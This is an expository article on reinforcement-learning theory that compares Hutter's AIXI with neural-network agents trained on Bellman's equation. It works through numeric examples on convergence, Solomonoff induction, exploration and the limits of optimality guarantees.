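# AIXI and neural-network agents that learn from Bellman's equation: how the two designs compare

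## Agents, rewards and Bellman's equation

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect reward in a world it knows nothing about in advance. It treats every computer program as a possible description of that world, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, proposed it as a way to define artificial intelligence mathematically. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) introduces the idea.

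The agents that engineers build and run look quite different from AIXI. Many consist of a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable settings. Training adjusts these settings so that the network comes closer to satisfying Bellman's equation. This equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it.

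Both designs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward. Both also draw on Bellman's equations. The neural-network agents learn from them, and Hutter describes AIXI's main idea as replacing the true probabilities in them, which the agent does not know, with a universal probability distribution.

### The interaction loop

At each step, an agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a single number. In one of Hutter's examples, a series of chess games, each step is one move, and the only positive reward is a 1 at the end of each game the agent wins.

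The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, given the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines environments the same way. This definition allows an environment to be random or deterministic, to have hidden workings, and to respond to something the agent did a thousand steps earlier.

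The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for this γ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, since it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter. Hutter's 2003 account instead adds up the rewards to a fixed last step, without discounting.

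The value of a history under a policy is the expected return from that point on. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Without such quantities, an agent could only try to maximize its next reward. Hutter remarks that such an agent would be very bad at chess, because almost no move earns a reward.

### Bellman's equation for states

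The equation is easiest to follow when the agent can observe everything relevant about its present situation, called the state. For example, suppose a farmer has one field, whose soil is either fertile or poor. Each season the farmer either plants the field or rests it. Planting earns 6 on fertile soil and 1 on poor soil, and leaves the soil poor. Resting earns nothing and leaves the soil fertile. In this example, γ is ½.

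Any return equals its first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ·Vπ(s′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the environment then moves to state s′ and gives reward r. The second sum is over all possible pairs of s′ and r. For a farmer who always plants, the equation for poor soil is V = 1 + ½V, so the value of poor soil is 2. The value of fertile soil is 6 + ½ · 2 = 7.

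The Bellman optimality equation has the best action where the first equation has the policy's average over actions:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ·V⋆(s′))

For Q-values the same condition is

Q⋆(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′))

In the field example, the solution to Bellman's equation is 8 for fertile soil and 4 for poor soil. On fertile soil, the Q-value is 8 for planting and 4 for resting. On poor soil, it is 3 for planting and 4 for resting. The best policy therefore alternates between planting and resting. A farmer who knows these four Q-values can follow it by picking the action with the larger one in each state, without any theory of soil.

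### Why repeated updates converge

Instead of using algebra, one can solve the equation by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round is called a Bellman update. With a first guess of zero, the estimates for the field are as follows.

| Updates | Fertile soil | Poor soil | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
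| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7.625 | 3.75 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 7.875 | 3.8125 | 0.1875 |

The first update counts only one season, so planting beats resting even on poor soil, by 1 to 0. The second update also counts the harvest of 6 that a rested field will yield, so resting comes out ahead on poor soil. A bad starting guess only delays convergence. If the guess is 100 for both states, the largest error starts at 96 and halves with each update, to 48, 24 and then 12.

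The error shrinks because the right-hand side multiplies the current estimates by γ. Suppose every estimate is off by at most e. The reward is not an estimate, so it adds no error. The average of the next-state estimates is also off by at most e, since, in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), "averaging can never enlarge the biggest coordinate". Multiplying that average by γ reduces the maximum error to γe. The maximum over actions is not a linear operation, so it needs a separate argument. If no number in a list changes by more than γe, the largest number in the list cannot change by more than γe either.

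Chen and colleagues prove that after k updates, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its starting value, so about ln(starting error / target error)/(1 − γ) updates are enough. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes at most 922 updates. This count doesn't depend on the number of states, although each update has to work through all of them.

The same argument rules out a second solution. If there were two, an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the general form of this argument, the Banach fixed-point theorem, to derive that each of the two Bellman equations has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. These results assume that the probabilities are known and that a table holds an exact entry for every state. If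 a network replaces the table, the estimates can diverge.

### States, observations and histories

In the farmer example, the state was the soil, which the farmer could see. The example relied on the Markov assumption, that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An environment that satisfies this assumption is called a Markov decision process.

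A single observation often falls short of this. Suppose the farmer sees only bare earth, whether the soil is fertile or poor. A policy that depends only on the current observation must treat every season the same way. Starting from fertile soil, the best such policy, even if random choices are allowed, is to plant every season, which has a value of 7. A farmer who remembers last season's action can get the full 8, because soil is always poor after planting and always fertile after resting.

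The whole history, by contrast, always satisfies the Markov assumption, because an environment is defined as a rule from histories and actions to probabilities. This is true even when some of the environment's workings are hidden. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a web demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, describes the general case as one in which a hidden state drives the environment and the agent receives incomplete and noisy signals of it. The history then determines the probability of each hidden state, and therefore of each next observation. Leike adds that in general no simpler summary of the past is enough.

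Bellman's equations therefore carry over, with histories in the role of states. If μ is the true environment and haor is the history h extended by one action, observation and reward, the optimality equation becomes

V⋆(h) = maxₐ Σ μ(o, r | h, a) · (r + γ·V⋆(haor))

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) characterise the optimal values as the only bounded solution of the equation in this form. The shrinking-error argument still holds, because it does not depend on the number of states.

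The values of histories, however, cannot be stored in a table. Majeed and Hutter (2020) note in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* that the set of histories is infinite. Even short histories are numerous. With two actions and two possible responses, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of twenty steps. No history ever recurs, because each step makes it longer. Hutter considers an agent that lives for about 2³² steps and faces 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and perception, so even a single camera image is not expected to repeat exactly. For this and other reasons, he prefers to write the optimal action in full, as a long alternation of maxima and averages, rather than in a "pseudo-recursive Bellman equation form".

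An agent that filled in such a table from experience would visit each row at most once and learn nothing from it about the next. An agent therefore needs a way to apply what it learned from past histories to new ones. AIXI does this with computer programs, and the neural-network agent does it with the weights of its network.

### Programs and their length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and its rules determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which rule applies next. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Hutter models the interaction loop with two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. The agent's machine writes an action on one tape. The environment's machine reads the action and writes a reward and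 an observation on another tape, which the agent's machine then reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot see, and the environment's work tape holds its hidden workings.

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a program, which is a string of bits that describes the machine to imitate. For a fixed universal machine, every environment that a computer could simulate corresponds to some finite program, so one can list all computable environments. The program for the farmer's field would be short, since it has to store only whether the last action was planting or resting.

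Program length then measures simplicity. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a random string of the same length usually has no program much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing a different universal machine changes this number by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings but can matter a good deal for short ones. More seriously, no algorithm can compute the number in general, because one can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure of having the shortest. Under the universal prior, a program of n bits has a weight of 2 to the power of minus n, the chance that n flips of a fair coin would spell it out. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1024 of its weight.

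### Neural networks

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The output might be one Q-value for each action. The network is trained by gradient descent, which measures the error of the output, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

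A network with a single weight w, whose output is w times its input, illustrates one such step. With w = 1, an input of 2 and a target of 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The error falls at a rate of 16 per unit of w, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. The step also changes the output for every other input except zero, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the other entries unchanged. Because each correction affects other outputs, a network can give sensible answers for situations it was not trained on, but training can also spoil answers that were already right.

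An ordinary network takes an input of fixed size, but a history keeps growing. A recurrent network instead carries forward a state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the newest input. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) uses a recurrent network for text adventure games, where Bellman's equation holds over histories of text and commands. The number of histories grows exponentially, so no lookup table could store their Q-values, and the network approximates them. How well this works depends on whether the state keeps the relevant information, which is just one bit for the farmer who sees only bare earth.

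### Two changes at once

Moving from AIXI to a network trained on Bellman's equation changes two things. One is the hypothesis class, which is the set of environments, value functions or policies that the agent can consider. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, while a network's contains only the functions that some setting of its weights can produce.

The other change is from a model-based agent to a model-free one. AIXI predicts what each course of action would lead to and plans by comparing the predictions, whereas an agent whose network outputs Q-values acts on learned values without predicting observations. The available theory does not clearly favour either method. For finite tables, Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods can learn from as little data as is theoretically possible, whether the data come from a simulator, live interaction or a fixed record,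 while standard versions of Q-learning, the classic model-free method, sometimes need more. However, the model-based methods use more memory and computation. The two approaches also tend to make different assumptions. According to Aslanides, model-free methods generally assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and Bayesian agents such as AIXI assume that the class of environments they consider contains the true one.

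Neither change requires the other. A network can serve as the model inside an agent that plans, and an agent that considers all programs could learn values instead of planning. Comparing the designs therefore means asking separately what an agent loses and gains when its hypothesis class shrinks from all programs to the settings of one network, and what happens when learned values replace planning.

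## How AIXI chooses an action

Both comparisons need an exact account of what AIXI does with its programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition on one line. Split in two for readability, it gives the action at step k for an agent that lives for m steps:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

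ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, U is a universal Turing machine, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. "Arg max" means the action that makes the expression after it largest. A percept is an observation together with its reward. The actions and percepts before step k have already happened, so only those from step k onward vary.

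In a simplified example of the calculation, an agent has m pulls on two levers, and only two programs could describe the levers. Under program A, which has 3 bits, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives none. Under program B, which has 5 bits, the left lever also gives 0.5, but the right lever gives 1. AIXI follows the same steps but considers every program instead of two.

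### The formula from the inside out

The machine U runs a program on a sequence of actions and prints a percept after each action. AIXI first compares the percepts for the steps already taken with the real ones and drops every program that got any of them wrong. Hutter describes this elimination as how AIXI learns. In the example, a left pull that gives a reward of 0.5 eliminates neither program, since both predicted it. A right pull eliminates A if the reward is 1, and B if it is 0.

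Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, which is 1/8 for A and 1/32 for B. Dividing each weight by their total, 5/32, gives A a share of 0.8 and B a share of 0.2. The formula omits this division because dividing every action's score by the same number does not change which score is highest.

AIXI also uses the remaining programs to make predictions. For any sequence of future actions, each program prints exactly one future, and the combined share of the programs that print a given future is the probability of that future. Before AIXI first pulls the right lever, it therefore expects that lever to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and no reward with probability 0.8.

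All of these programs are deterministic, so Hutter represents an environment that involves chance as a mixture of deterministic ones. If a fair coin decides each observation, for example, a program can begin with c bits that mean "copy out what follows" and continue with a list of coin flips. Each flip on the list adds one bit, which halves the program's weight. After n flips, the program with the correct list has a weight of 2^(−c) · 2^(−n), which is the weight of the copying rule times the probability that a fair coin would produce those flips.

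An agent with the single hypothesis "fair coin" would get the same number from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened. One can therefore also write ξ as a weighted average of environments that involve chance. Aslanides sees Bayesian learning as generalising the philosopher Karl Popper's scheme of conjecture and refutation. A hypothesis loses weight if it assigned the evidence a low probability, and its weight falls to zero if it ruled the evidence out.

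The rest of the formula uses the predictions to choose an action, working backwards from step m. For every history that could precede the action at step m, AIXI finds the action with the highest expected total reward. One step earlier, it averages these highest totals over the percepts that might come next and picks the action with the highest average. It repeats this back to step k.

The maxima and averages have to alternate because a later action may depend on an earlier percept. If the agent had to fix all its pulls in advance, each right pull would add 0.2 on average and each left pull 0.5, so the best plan would be to pull left every time, however large m is. An agent that can react can instead pull right once and stay with the right lever only if that pull gives a reward. The formula covers every such plan because each average over percepts has a new choice of action inside it.

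Hutter's 2003 account also gives an equivalent definition that doesn't alternate between maximizing and summing. For each policy that agrees with the actions so far, it adds up the future rewards the policy would earn with every program that fits the history, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI takes the action chosen by the policy with the highest total.

### Solomonoff induction

The innermost sum goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting sequences. Solomonoff induction involves no actions. It gives a string of symbols x the weight

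M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output starts with x

and the probability that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x). Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, illustrate this with the weather, writing 0 for a rainy day and 1 for a sunny one. After the record 0101000, the probability of sun tomorrow is the weight of all programs whose output starts with 01010001, divided by the weight of all programs whose output starts with 0101000. The method keeps every explanation that fits the data, a principle that Catt and Hutter trace to Epicurus, but prefers simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends.

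In 1978 Solomonoff proved how well this works. Suppose that the data come from a probability distribution μ that some program can compute. The predictor does not know μ. For sequences of zeros and ones,

expected value of Σₜ (M(1 | x₁…xₜ) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ))² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The sum covers all time steps, without end, and yet it cannot exceed about 0.35 times the length of that program. If the program has 100 bits, the limit is 34.7. The prediction can then be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 steps on average, since each such step adds at least 0.01 to the sum. The bound does not tell anyone when those steps will occur.

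The reason for such a limit is easiest to see if the sequence is deterministic and its shortest program has K bits. This program never makes a mistake, so it stays in the sum and keeps the weight of the record so far at 2^(−K) or more. The weight starts at 1 or less and drops by at least half whenever the predictor gives the symbol that comes next a probability of ½ or less, so this can happen at most K times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a finer version of this count by adding up, over all time, one minus the probability the predictor gave to the correct symbol. The total is at most K · ln 2, or about 69 for a program of 100 bits.

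The errors of a predictor that knows μ offer another yardstick, since even that predictor goes wrong when the data are noisy. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* has a bound on the difference between the two as its central result. In the form that Hutter gives in 2003, if the informed predictor expects to make L errors, Solomonoff's predictor expects to make at most

2 · K(μ) · ln 2 + 2 · √(L · K(μ) · ln 2)

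more. For a program of 100 bits and L = 10,000, this is about 1,800 extra errors. If the informed predictor makes no errors at all, Solomonoff's makes at most 139.

Other theories of learning also tie the amount of data needed to the length of a description. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), if a rule of ℓ bits fits every training example, and there are at least (ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With 100 bits, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 740 examples are enough. Solomonoff's bound is more suitable for an agent because this result requires independent examples, all from the same source, while an agent's observations depend on everything it did before.

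Hutter extends Solomonoff's bound to agents by treating the actions as given. The predictions of ξ therefore approach those of the true environment along the history the agent experiences. They need not be right about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always pulls the left lever can correctly predict a reward of 0.5 every time without ever learning what reward the right lever gives.

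Good prediction alone therefore does not guarantee a high reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under some universal priors AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. Catt and Hutter also point out that a predictor must be incomputable to satisfy Solomonoff's bound on prediction error for every computable μ.

### Bellman's equation with the mixture in it

A weighted average of environments is itself an environment, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves. It too gives a probability for each percept, given the history and the latest action. One can therefore put ξ into Bellman's equation wherever the unknown true environment would go:

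Q⋆(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(haor, a′))

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI as the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q⋆ in the mixture. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, γ is 1 and all values after step m are zero. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly until step m gives the long alternation of maxima and averages.

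The equation has no separate learning rule because the history haor on the right-hand side is one percept longer than h, and the probabilities that ξ gives after haor take that percept into account. If a right pull gives a reward of 1, program B has all the weight in every later history. The value of an action therefore includes the value of what the agent would learn by taking it. Because the states are whole histories, the equation does not require the Markov assumption. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that convergence guarantees are hard to prove without such assumptions.

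*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses the one exception to the match between AIXI and Bellman's equation. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the next percept can add up to less than 1. A program that stops before step m never prints a full record up to m, so the one-line formula leaves out the program and any rewards it would have given before stopping, whereas Bellman's equation includes those rewards.

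Leike and Hutter construct a case in which Bellman's equation and Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime lead to different actions. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.1, and the environment then continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows Bellman's equation takes the first action. Hutter's original definition counts only futures that never end, so an agent that follows it takes the second. If the environment is certain to continue, the two definitions agree. Leike and Hutter recommend the Bellman version because it is easier to approximate.

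AIXI and the neural-network agents share an equation but solve it differently. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) describes both approaches. Given a complete specification of the environment, an algorithm can calculate the values directly. AIXI does this with ξ as the specification, and plans afresh at each step with the updated mixture rather than keeping value estimates from the step before. Without a complete specification, an agent can use temporal-difference learning, as the typical network agent does, and correct its value estimates from experience using the equation.

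The probabilities in the equation also differ, because AIXI averages over what its programs predict, while the network learns from percepts that the real environment produced. In the two-lever example, a network agent would be estimating the reward the right lever actually gives, and would first need some reason to pull it.

### When the right lever is worth a try

An agent that always pulls left earns 0.5m over m pulls. Suppose it starts with the right lever instead. With probability 0.8 the pull pays nothing, and the agent switches to the left lever for the other m − 1 pulls. With probability 0.2 the pull pays 1, and the agent stays with the right lever to the end. The expected total is

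0.8 · 0.5 · (m − 1) + 0.2 · m = 0.6m − 0.4

This is more than 0.5m only if m is greater than 4. Bellman's equation gives the same answer one row at a time. Each entry below is the expected total for an agent that has not yet tried the right lever and chooses optimally after the current pull.

| Pulls remaining | Left now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
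| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

With six pulls remaining, for example, pulling left earns 0.5 and leaves five pulls worth 2.6, for a total of 3.1. Trying the right lever first is worth 3.2, so putting off the experiment lowers the expected reward by 0.1. An agent with more than four pulls left therefore tries the right lever at once. With 100 pulls, it expects 59.6, compared with 50 from pulling only the left lever. The experiment loses the agent 0.5 if program A is true and gains it 50 if B is true.

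AIXI's calculation includes no separate reward for exploring. On average the right pull earns 0.3 less than a left pull, and AIXI makes it only because it expects the information to add more than that to its reward over the remaining steps. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, contrast this with designs that add a bonus for novelty. Suppose a third lever gave no reward but displayed a new random picture at each pull. A large enough bonus would keep an agent pulling it. AIXI would never pull it if the pictures had no bearing on reward under either program, since each pull would give up 0.5 in reward and reveal nothing useful. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

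With only two programs, one pull of the right lever shows which is correct. The full AIXI also considers programs under which the right lever starts to pay on the second pull, or on the hundredth. These programs still have some weight after a first pull that pays nothing, so AIXI uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether to try again.

With two programs, the right lever is worth trying when the number of pulls, m, is greater than 2 to the power of the difference in length between the programs. Here B is two bits longer than A, so m must exceed 2² = 4. If B were ten bits longer, m would have to exceed 1,024, and at twenty bits, about a million. With discounting and no last step, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces m, so γ must be greater than 0.75 for the original levers.

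The difference in length between programs A and B depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine where B has 3 bits and A has 5, the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and AIXI pulls that lever even if it can pull only once. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the long run, but Genewein and colleagues caution that it may matter in practice. It can matter a lot in the lever example, because each extra bit in program B doubles the lifetime the agent needs before the experiment is worthwhile.

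## What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve

In the lever example, the lengths of two programs determined whether AIXI ever tried the better lever. AIXI's general guarantees also depend on its starting weights. The strongest ones concern an average over all environments, but an agent acts in only one, and AIXI's guarantees for a single environment are much weaker. Both kinds of guarantee help show what an agent loses when a neural network replaces the programs.

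### The best average

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition: no other policy has a higher expected return in the mixture ξ. The value of a policy π in the mixture is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

Vξ(π) = Σ wν · Vν(π), over all environments ν in the class

Here wν is the starting weight of environment ν, and Vν(π) is the expected return of π in that environment from the first step on.

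As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. In the lever example, an agent that always pulls left does slightly better than AIXI if program A is true.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that such an agent is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since every weight is positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which already has the highest possible. Another policy can still beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. For example, with 100 pulls, the agent that always pulls left gains 0.5 under program A (weight 0.8) and loses 50 under program B (weight 0.2), so its weighted gain is 0.4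 and its weighted loss is 10.

### When AIXI catches up with an informed agent

A more ambitious goal is to eventually do as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the optimal value in every environment in the class as the history grows. Hutter's main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

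The proof takes only a few steps. Call the difference between the optimal value in an environment and a policy's value there the policy's shortfall. The optimal values are fixed, so the policy with the highest weighted average value also has the lowest weighted total of shortfalls. Its total is therefore no larger than that of a self-optimising rival. The shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by its weight wμ, is one part of this total, so

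AIXI's shortfall in μ ≤ (rival's weighted total of shortfalls) / wμ

If the rival's average shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, so does AIXI's. Dividing by wμ can make the guarantee weak for a long time. For an environment with a weight of 1/1024, the bound is 1,024 times the rival's total.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and a finite or countable class of environments that contains the true one. Its undiscounted form compares a series of agents with longer and longer fixed lifetimes. Hutter also proves a discounted form, which covers a single agent whose history keeps growing.

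The class of ergodic Markov decision processes meets the condition. In these, some policy visits every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. The farmer's field is an example. Hutter's self-optimising policy for this class acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts optimally for those estimates. Over a million steps, it would take 10,000 random actions, or 1% of the total, and its estimates would have errors of the order of 1%. The discounted form also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit. Weighting the reward at step k by 1/k² achieves this, but a fixed discount factor such as 0.99 does not.

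The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition of the self-optimising theorem. Suppose an environment begins with a choice between two doors. Every future reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. A second environment swaps the doors. Both environments have short programs, and no policy can do well in both. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the theorem does not apply to AIXI with its full class of programs.

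Even in this class, AIXI's predictions along its own path become accurate, so its estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this kind of convergence requires the hypothesis class to contain the true environment (a "grain of truth"), but it doesn't require the environment to be Markov or ergodic.

### A scale with AIXI at the top

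In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the weighted average into a measure of intelligence. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · Vν(π), over all computable environments ν

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν and each value lies between 0 and 1. This is the formula for Vξ(π) with the universal prior as its weights, so AIXI has the highest score by definition. The measure also grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had introduced together with AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore no independent evidence that it is intelligent.

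No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives full reward and another that never gives any. Leike and Hutter show that, with discounting, computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. A lookup table could store AIXI's action for every possible history up to a certain length, and the policy could do anything after that. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a table covering 459 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI. No one could build this table, but its high score shows how much the discounted measure depends on early rewards.

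Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe possible progress beyond human-level AI. They place a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts much higher on the scale than a system with roughly median human ability. AIXI is the upper end, which computable systems can approach but not reach. They do not calculate scores for real systems. They caution that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and a network's architecture and training procedure, or between a trained network and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised network might still do better than AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks.

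How much the top of this scale means depends on how the environments are weighted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that leads Legg and Hutter to favour simple ones. Accepting Occam's razor still leaves a difficulty, because which environments count as simple depends on the choice of universal machine.

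### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how much harm a bad choice of machine can do. They start with any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and define an environment that punishes every departure from it. As long as the agent follows π, this punishing environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the original mixture ξ. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. The new mixture is

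ξ′ = ½ · (punishing environment) + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has a share of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, of the total weight. Every computable environment still has some weight through ξ, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture.

While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ predict the same percepts equally well, so nothing the agent sees can change the punishing environment's 99% share of the weight. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, since it leads to zero reward with a probability of 99%. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.01. Always pulling the left lever has a value of 0.5, so AIXI would never try the right lever, even with unlimited time and even if the right lever always gave a reward of 1. If π's expected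 value drops to 0.01 or less, AIXI would lose little by deviating, and the result no longer rules out a deviation.

The change of machine would barely affect a pure predictor. For ε = 0.01, programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the new one, which raises the upper bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error for a deterministic sequence by about 5. The predictor recovers because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, whereas AIXI never sees the data that would correct it.

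Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, an AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does too, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

The Legg–Hutter score also depends on the choice of universal machine. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a sufficiently bad policy, its score under the original machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under some other machines, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same is true of a neural-network agent with a fixed random seed, because it is also a computable policy.

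Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A rival that dominated a given policy would have to choose a different action at some history. But one can define an environment that leads to this history and then gives full reward forever after the policy's action and no reward after the rival's. A short program can implement this environment, since it only needs to store one history and one action. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the policy.

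### Why AIXI is not optimal in the long run

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two senses in which an agent such as AIXI might eventually behave optimally, whatever its prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall in expected future reward, measured from its current position, goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these shortfalls over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero.

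Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. The key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring, even though the environment may still contain something better.

Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no deterministic policy can achieve the strong version if a computer can calculate the discount weights. In their proof, an agent can choose "up", which gives a reward of ½, or "down", which gives none. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down", since each run would lower its value. A second environment is identical up to that point, but in it a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 is long enough. The agent never makes such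 a run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. It continues to get at most ½, while the best policy has a value of at least ¾.

No deterministic policy that a computer can run achieves even the weak version. An environment could run a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy does not choose. The policy would then receive no reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. This argument applies both to network agents and to computable approximations of AIXI. If the policy need not be computable, a weakly optimal agent exists for a fixed discount factor, but none exists for weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), because the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age and each exploration would have to last too long.

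### Agents that explore more

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the lever example, the agent would draw program B with probability 0.2 and then pull the right lever, however few pulls remained.

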